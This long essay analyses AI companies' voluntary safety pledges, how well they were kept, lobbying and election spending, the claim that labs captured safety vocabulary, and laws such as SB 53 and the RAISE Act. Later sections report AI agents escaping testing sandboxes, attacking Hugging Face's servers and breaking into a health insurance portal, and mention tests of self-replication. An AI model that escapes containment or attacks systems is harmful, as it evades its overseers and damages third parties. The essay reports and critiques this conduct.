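Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically wrote that a model would need stronger safeguards if it gave "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without specifying how much help was meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts to trick the model that could succeed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, rather than committing to take them.

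Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best passage any rival had written on each criterion. This suggests that companies could promise much more than they do. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, but the researchers acknowledge that a company may find it easier to write an ambitious framework when its models aren't dangerous enough to trigger it.

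The White House commitments mostly didn't require documents, so it is harder to tell what is missing. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only five reported safety evaluations. The average score for watermarking was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir gets no marks in the first and full marks in the second. Both figures may be unfair to companies that have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Except in the sixth commitment, the companies had never promised to publish evidence.

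A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. Meta has claimed that it kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, and Salesforce has pointed to its bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims because they thought sharing had to mean more than publishing, and because Salesforce hadn't specified that its programme covered AI. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done to meet them, although readers have to take the company's word for what it has done.

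### Promises made and then not kept

There are only a few documented cases of a company failing to do something it had clearly promised. The clearest involves xAI, which committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual model report. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded thresholds in the draft framework xAI had published that February. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. It also changed "would" to "may" in several places and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that xAI might notify them.

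Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, and that three of them had yet to do so by late April. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the responsible British department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

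Companies also promised in Seoul to explain changes in their approach. Google DeepMind's third framework dropped its definition of dangerous acceleration in AI research, which had given twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes or for the ones xAI made. If they are right, both companies broke their promise. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its commitment to pause.

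The Future of Life Institute compares policy with conduct more directly in its section on whistleblowers. Its reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found similar mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

In other cases, outsiders can't tell whether companies kept their pledges. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, announced in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but it didn't say which companies had shared what. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. Wang and colleagues had nevertheless given the company full marks for information sharing, partly because of its testing agreement with the American AI Safety Institute. The two findings don't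 necessarily conflict, since a company can share information without a rule requiring it.

Compliance can also get worse after it is scored. OpenAI ranked first in the White House study, which used evidence from 2024. But among six developers that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has scored since 2023, OpenAI fell from second to sixth and Meta from first to fifth. Because these are rankings, part of each fall may be due to other developers improving.

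### One pledge from wording to outcome

The most demanding commitment in the Seoul text is, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if companies can't keep its risks below their thresholds. It is also the part of the pledge closest to the moratorium some people were asking for.

To keep this promise, a company first needs a threshold. Eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework that could contain one. Among the other twelve, xAI gave one of the clearest figures for harm from misuse: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of deaths. But these figures describe the size of a disaster, and the Seoul pledge is about risk, which also depends on how likely the disaster is. Stelling and colleagues found no company that specified the probability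 it would accept.

The framework also has to commit the company to stopping. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest on this requirement, with 50% each, and the other eight got 25% or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest level of danger. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not count.

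The Seoul text makes no exception for companies whose rivals are careless, but by late 2025 the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let the company take competitors' behaviour into account. The companies can defend this under the pledge, which lets them define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and the danger one model adds does depend on what else is available. The Frontier Model Forum has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, the standard can fall without any of them breaking its commitments.

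By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

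Two important tests came after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. In September OpenAI's Astra model reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. The company had pledged to halt development at that level until it had adequate safeguards. In November Anthropic reached its own threshold for automated AI research, but reaching that threshold no longer triggered a pause.

It would be hard to prove that either company broke the Seoul pledge. The pledge allows a company to continue if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, which leaves the judgment to the company. A developer can set the threshold, measure the risk, decide that its safeguards are good enough and revise the framework while staying within the wording, provided it explains itself. An outsider could show that a company had broken its apparent promise to stop only if the company admitted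 that the risk was too high and carried on anyway.

### Do vague promises lead to weak compliance?

These studies can't show whether companies with more specific safety frameworks are better at keeping their pledges. Eight companies appear in both the White House study and the SaferAI study, and their rankings correlate at about 86% on the measure that Ren and colleagues used for safety benchmarks. So companies with more specific frameworks also tended to score better on the White House commitments. But both teams scored published documents, and large companies with big policy departments publish more of them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% in the White House study, against 41% for the other companies. Stelling and colleagues also took marks off for vague language, so their scores can't show what effect vague language has.

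Comparing the White House promises with one another doesn't show a clear link between specific wording and compliance either. The promise to reward people who report weaknesses is fairly specific, and companies averaged 34% on it. The seventh commitment, on risks to society, is so broad that Wang and colleagues questioned whether such promises mean anything, yet companies averaged 55% on it. Within that commitment, twelve companies got credit for "advancing AI safety research" but only two for "empowering trust and safety teams", although the phrases are about equally vague.

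The scorers were generous about what counted. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Vague promises are easier to keep, or to appear to keep, so a company can score well on one while changing very little. xAI, by contrast, had some of the most specific thresholds in the industry and still released Grok 4 without the promised results.

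To settle the question, someone with inside access would have to follow many promises by the same companies, some precise and some vague, and see which ones changed a decision. METR has had such access at Anthropic, but only to examine particular risks.

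## The argument that the companies captured the vocabulary

A company could keep every pledge it made and still have taken the AI safety movement's language away from it. People who say that AI companies captured the vocabulary are making an argument with four premises:

1. The companies adopted the movement's words.
2. Using those words brought them trust, recruits or lighter regulation.
3. The words came to demand less of them.
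4. Critics lost the means to object.

If only the first three were true, the companies would have made promises, received credit for them and broken some, which is bad but common. The charge of capture holds only if critics have also lost the means to object, as the queer activists in Vermont did.

### Did the companies adopt the movement's words?

The companies plainly use the words, but it is less clear that they adopted them from others. Company staff helped to define "frontier AI" and "responsible scaling", and some founders worried about extinction before they had a company. The best reply to the first premise is therefore that the companies could not capture vocabulary that was already their own.

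That reply works for Anthropic and, in their early years, for OpenAI and DeepMind. It doesn't work for Amazon, Samsung or Naver, which had no roots in the movement but signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. By 2024, large technology companies were signing commitments written in the language of a small circle of researchers because governments asked them to. The premise holds for "alignment" at every company, because the movement had given the word a meaning well before anyone had a product to describe with it.

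### Did the words bring trust, recruits or lighter regulation?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a friendly US Senate committee that AI could do significant harm to the world, and proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in Brussels to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The lobbying makes his testimony look insincere, though a company can sincerely want one kind of rule and object to another.

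The safety vocabulary won the companies little trust from voters, whatever trust it won them in Washington. In November 2026 Americans rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that he thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres, and AI systems that would supposedly automate jobs "and maybe kill us all". If he is right, talk of extinction may have reduced public goodwill towards the industry.

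There is better evidence that the vocabulary helped the companies recruit. Joe Carlsmith is unlikely to have left Open Philanthropy for a lab that dismissed the danger, and by Oliver Habryka's estimate, most AI safety researchers already worked at AI companies in 2023. But people who join a company because they fear AI can also cause trouble for it, as OpenAI's president found in 2026.

The companies' positions on actual bills show more about their views on regulation than their general statements do. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman asked for licensing. It said such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and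 drive people out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it.

SB 53, the narrower bill that became law in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

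The companies also disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were lobbying for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

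| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Sought amendments, then cautiously favoured it | Opposed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Asked California to accept EU or federal agreements instead | Endorsed it before it passed | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for it | Opposed the ten-year ban | Pressed for the ban through lobbyists |
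| Election money (2025–26) | Its president funded a group that wants light regulation | Funded a non-profit tied to a group that wants stronger safeguards | Set up super PACs of its own |

Anthropic's record is less consistent than the table suggests, because the bill it drafted in 2026 would have overridden much state law. The company could answer that it objects only to removing state rules without replacing them with a federal standard.

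OpenAI's letter about SB 53 is the best evidence that safety language can help a company avoid regulation. In it, the company offered a set of safety commitments, partly voluntary, as a substitute for a state law. Something similar happened on 29 September 2026, when technology executives signed an accord at the White House. The news site Deadline, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as a self-regulation pact that President Trump praised as "morally binding".

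But the tactic has a poor record in the states. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, and New York passed the RAISE Act. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't say that the companies' own promises were enough.

### Where the political money went

AI companies and a few rich individuals, including Altman, gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. A dark money group doesn't disclose where its money comes from.

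The two main super PAC networks took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wanted light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Sledge reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections.

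Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

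Leading the Future did worse after that. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and by October it was spending $200,000 to support a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That month, Altman concluded that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two super PACs linked to the group then spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Hashim and Irwin think the group's position on preemption had become untenable because voters wanted regulation. They have some stake in the story, since their newsletter's reporting reportedly helped turn OpenAI's staff against the group.

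In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, White (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the combined $250 million that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent. In the races where the money could have mattered, most of it went to losing candidates. But crypto accounted for about $170 million of the total, so the results are better evidence about crypto than about AI.

Companies also lobby between elections. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links that quarter's rise in spending to the prospect of more regulation. These sums show that the companies care what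 Congress does, but they don't show what the companies asked it for.

This spending is weaker evidence for the second premise than it first appears. Leading the Future based its case on jobs, innovation and competition with China, so its donors evidently did not expect the word "safety" to prevent regulation. Anthropic, which uses the movement's language most, spent its money supporting more regulation.

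A defender of the premise can answer that the two approaches work well together. OpenAI could discuss catastrophic risk in its own publications while its president paid, as a private citizen, to defeat a legislator who had written a law about it. Campaign Legal Center complains more broadly, about Anthropic too, that when a few companies pay for most of the political argument about AI, they crowd out everyone else, whatever they argue for. That is a good objection to how Americans finance elections, but it doesn't show that anyone captured the vocabulary of AI safety.

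### Did the words come to demand less?

The companies' documents support the third premise. Anthropic's policy no longer requires the company to pause when it is level with a careless rival, and "aligned" can now mean obedient. One could reply that "catastrophic risk" and "frontier model" have become more binding, because California attached duties to them that no company can remove.

SB 53 is weaker than that suggests. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, but mostly leaves the developer to decide how strict the framework is. A company that wants to promise less can revise its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and the state will then enforce the revised version. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1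 trillion.

### Have critics lost the means to object?

In 2023, Habryka feared that his objections would soon count for little, and he called the process the "capture of the AI Safety field by AGI companies". He granted in *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* that he could still withhold his endorsement, but he expected that the people whose endorsements mattered would increasingly be those willing to give them. Nobody would need to silence him, because officials and journalists would have plenty of other experts to call, many of them employed by labs.

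Both men thought that lab employees should write down in advance what would make them quit publicly. Otherwise a worried employee can always find a reason to stay longer, such as the influence they would lose by leaving. In most industries people see the conflict at once. An environmentalist who takes a job in an oil company's lobbying department doesn't usually expect old colleagues to regard it as environmental work, but many people in AI safety regard a policy job at a lab as a natural next step.

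Some of the dependence was contractual. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements, but for several years its best-informed critics had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine four places where the field forms its views: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another, and that the community is held together by ideas from effective altruism and money from donors who share them. Members of the community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. On this view, the field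 had few outsiders to check its ideas and few funders to choose from even before the labs began hiring from it, so the labs did not corrupt an independent field. The argument is about how the community produces knowledge, and a close-knit community can still be right about AI.

The movement's election money now raises the same difficulty. Public First depends heavily on Anthropic, and Hashim and Irwin note that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have helped to fund the other safety groups. Groups funded this way can freely attack Leading the Future, but it is less clear that they could campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

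Habryka's prediction has come only partly true. METR depends on the labs for access, yet it publicly contradicted Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which some of those labs opposed. But it is hard to count the people who did go quiet.

### New words, and what happened to them

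Some critics responded by changing their vocabulary. By about 2022 a few people in the movement, half joking, had begun to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" because they thought "AI safety" had come to cover too much. Most of the company documents that supposedly diluted the term came after this. Groups founded later put their demand in their name, as PauseAI did in 2023.

The largest such effort was the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement leaves out "frontier", "responsible scaling" and "catastrophic risk". It keeps "safely",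 but has scientists and the public decide what is safe, so that a company can't decide alone.

In 2023 some advocates avoided the word "superintelligence" because it sounded like science fiction to officials. Campaigners later returned to it, partly because it named something a government could ban. Politicians have since taken it up. In October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

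In Vermont, the queer arguments receded from the press, including the movement's own. The argument for stopping AI has instead moved from web forums into a Senate campaign. Giving up "safe" and "responsible" was a real loss for the critics, because everybody likes those words and the companies can now use them more easily. But the critics kept their argument and found other people willing to make it.

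The new word, "superintelligence", may be harder to keep. Companies were already using it to recruit and advertise, and in 2025 Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Then, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

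If that definition covers all AI, a campaigner who wants to prohibit superintelligence will seem, in official language, to want to prohibit chatbots and spam filters. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called the order an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump says the term is more accurate. Under either explanation, the effect fits Lewin's category of resignifying.

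Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "superintelligence" hasn't worked yet. El-Sayed made his proposal two weeks after the order, and there is no sign that anyone thought he meant all AI. In December some federal agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But if anyone does capture the vocabulary, it may be a government that wants the industry to grow rather than the labs.

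### Three accusations that contradict one another

People with very different politics say that AI companies have exploited talk of safety. They often cite one another, but they disagree about what the companies did wrong.

Safety advocates such as Habryka and Siméon Campos think the warning was sound and the companies diluted it. They want the old commitments back, or stronger ones.

Scholars who study AI's present harms think the warning suited the industry all along. Jack Stilgoe took part in a fringe event on the eve of the Bletchley summit. Its topics, as listed by Making Science Public, included climate, policing and borders, workers' rights and surveillance, which he thought ministers should have been discussing. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the prospect of AGI to cut off arguments about jobs, energy and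 their own market power. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that chief executives benefit when the public debates their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

Opponents of regulation think safety talk is a way to shut out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people to capture regulators, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described being afraid of the technology. Andreessen had made a more careful version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups wanted laws against selling alcohol, the Baptists because they thought drink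 was wicked and the bootleggers because they profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen thought some supporters of AI regulation were sincere, like the Baptists, while others were like the bootleggers because they ran large AI companies and wanted the government to protect them from new ones.

These accusations can't all be true of the same company. If safety language won the labs lighter regulation, as the advocates say, then it did not cause the many state laws that Sacks complains about. If the warning was a distraction from the start, as Stilgoe's side holds, then the advocates are wrong to think something of value was lost when companies softened it. Sacks sees Anthropic's support for SB 53 as evidence of capture. An advocate would more likely see it as evidence against capture, and a scholar of present harms might find it irrelevant, because the law doesn't address bias or surveillance.

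Sacks's accusation fits SB 53 badly, because the law's revenue threshold spares nearly all start-ups the strictest duties. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was closer to what Andreessen feared, although Altman wanted licences only for the most powerful models and Congress never created them. By 2026 Altman had moved nearer to Sacks's position. In an interview with Politico, he described the view that AI's dangers justify leaving it to a single lab, which would then distribute the benefits, and called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which evidently thought he meant it, replied that its proposed rules cover only the most advanced models. Yet only three weeks earlier, Altman had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

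The present-harms accusation explains the Bletchley agenda well. Its claim that the risks are "mostly imaginary" is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into a health insurance portal and another company's servers, both in 2026. It also assumes that fear is good publicity for the companies, and the 2026 elections give some reason to doubt that. The advocates' accusation is the best supported of the three where a company controls the text, but its claim that critics can no longer object is overstated.

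### Perhaps they meant it

The main rival explanation for the spread of these words is that the people using them meant what they said. Shane Legg was predicting human extinction in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell, and Amodei was writing about AI accidents well before Anthropic existed. Both raised these concerns too early for marketing to be a likely motive.

Employees provide better evidence than founders because some of them spent their own money in support of their beliefs in 2026. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while their company's president was funding the campaign against him. Anthropic's employees also gave to the pro-regulation side, but their donations are weaker evidence because they agreed with their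 chief executive.

The pressure on Brockman eventually worked. He and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million in total, but at the end of September it emerged that he would not give the rest, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits the staff with his reversal. Hashim and Irwin put the lost donation at $25 million, about as much as the group's affiliates had spent on the whole election by mid-October.

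Sincere belief can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for Samsung's signature in Seoul or for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 so soon after asking to be regulated. A company that welcomes regulation in general but resists each particular bill is doing what we would expect if it were acting in its own interest. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it would otherwise be, because the company already published most of what the law requires.

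Sincere belief in the danger is also compatible with capture. Andreessen's story separates Baptists from bootleggers, but at a frontier lab the same person can be both. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and that careful people should therefore build it first, has both a moral and a financial reason to want the company to win. Outsiders can't tell from what that person writes about safety which reason motivates them. They can tell only when the two reasons conflict, and there have been few such cases. In the clearest so far, OpenAI employees, many of them shareholders, spent their own money on a candidate who wanted to regulate their company.

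## The argument that the movement's ideas prevailed

The OpenAI employees who backed Alex Bores are also evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the AI safety movement won. That argument has four premises too:

1. The shared words carried the movement's account of the danger.
2. Companies that used the words became answerable to them.
3. Governments then made the words binding.
4. The companies changed what they did.

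If only the first two were true, the movement would have recognition and little else, which Gamson called co-optation. The movement can claim new advantages as well only if the law or the companies' conduct has changed.

### Who repeats the warning now

In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks from "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", according to AGORA's copy of the act. Of these risks, loss of control is the one that critics of the Bletchley summit had called science fiction. Less than two years later, the legislature cited it as a reason for a law.

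The warning has also reached organisations outside the movement. In November 2026 four non-profits asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes years of warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and adds that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

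It is less clear that the vocabulary is what persuaded people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, observes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had been documented within a year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. Jack Goldstone's objection to Gamson, that people may credit a movement with a change that events caused, applies here. The Hugging Face break-in could alarm people who had never heard of Nick Bostrom. The movement can reasonably claim that it had a name for the problem, and some tests for it, before most people thought the problem existed.

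California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI that same month, seems to accept only half of the movement's diagnosis. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. It calls the Hugging Face attack the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, at a company that put growth first. On this account, a better-run company could have prevented the attack. Many people in the movement think nobody, not even a well-run company, knows how to control much more capable systems. Yet the complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who share the movement's fear of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

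### Why governments dropped the word "safety"

Governments took "safety", the movement's central word, out of the names of their own events and institutions, which is odd if the movement's frame had won. Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and its agenda covered AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. India, the next host, chose the name AI Impact Summit.

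Three days after the Paris meeting ended, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work wouldn't change. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That reasoning is close to the movement's own complaint that "AI safety" had come to cover too much, and people who worry about discrimination lost the most from the change.

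The American government gave a different reason when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told the new center to resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology, but also to test for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He evidently associated the old name with regulation, which he wanted less of.

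The reply that the work continued is mostly true in Britain. Two months after the change of name, the institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running. That summer it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Both projects would make little sense if the institute were concerned only with criminals using chatbots. In the United States the tests continued too, but their purpose shifted somewhat towards competition with China. One of the center's best-known early reports found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

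Still, the new name suggests a different source of danger. "Security" usually implies an enemy, such as a terrorist or a foreign state, and makes the developer look like a potential victim. The movement had said that developers racing one another were a large part of the problem. A security institute can study that problem, as Britain's does, but the new name makes it easier for a minister to ignore.

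### Suing the companies over their own words

Bonta's suit relies at least partly on OpenAI's own safety statements. It brings two kinds of claim. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements to the public. The other alleges a public nuisance, as a state might against a factory that pollutes a river. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise separates the charge of making deceptive safety claims from that of putting the public at risk.

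The state's complaint says OpenAI repeatedly gave misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure "sandboxes", environments that software isn't supposed to be able to leave. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. But it would have been harder to accuse OpenAI of deception if the company had never promised secure testing.

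The nuisance claim would be much the same if OpenAI had said nothing, because it rests on the danger to anyone with a computer on the internet.

Bonta quotes the companies' reassurances to show that they were misleading, whereas the four non-profits quote the companies' warnings as admissions. The non-profits argue that a court should stop a company that has no reliable way to control its technology and whose chief executive says the technology might kill everyone.

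These suits could make companies say less, because their lawyers may advise executives neither to promise that a model is safe nor to guess at the odds of disaster. SB 53 tries to limit this effect by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Securities law also counters it, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks. The non-profits quote an amended prospectus in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

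So the second premise holds up fairly well, but it doesn't show that the words caused better behaviour. Both suits followed the break-ins of 2026, which the assurances Bonta quotes hadn't prevented.

### What the laws require

The main support for the third premise comes from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Each requires large developers to write down how they manage the worst risks, follow what they have written, and report serious incidents.

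Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The internal summaries matter because a company can use its most dangerous model for months before selling it. The public won't see these summaries or individual incident reports, since the act exempts both from public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

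New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and model reports. But New York adds a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations.

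The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance some other way. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

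| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | The same | Give it to the AI Office and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
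| Enforcer | Attorney general only | New state office and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

For a company with sales of €20 billion a year, 3% is €600 million. California would have to prove several hundred separate violations to impose a comparable fine.

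### Which sense became law

A developer that promised "responsible scaling" could have meant that it would stop if its safeguards fell short, or only that it would explain how it handles risk. SB 53 makes the second, weaker meaning a legal duty. A developer must describe its thresholds and safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model, but the act doesn't set a limit on risk or forbid the release of a model that exceeds one.

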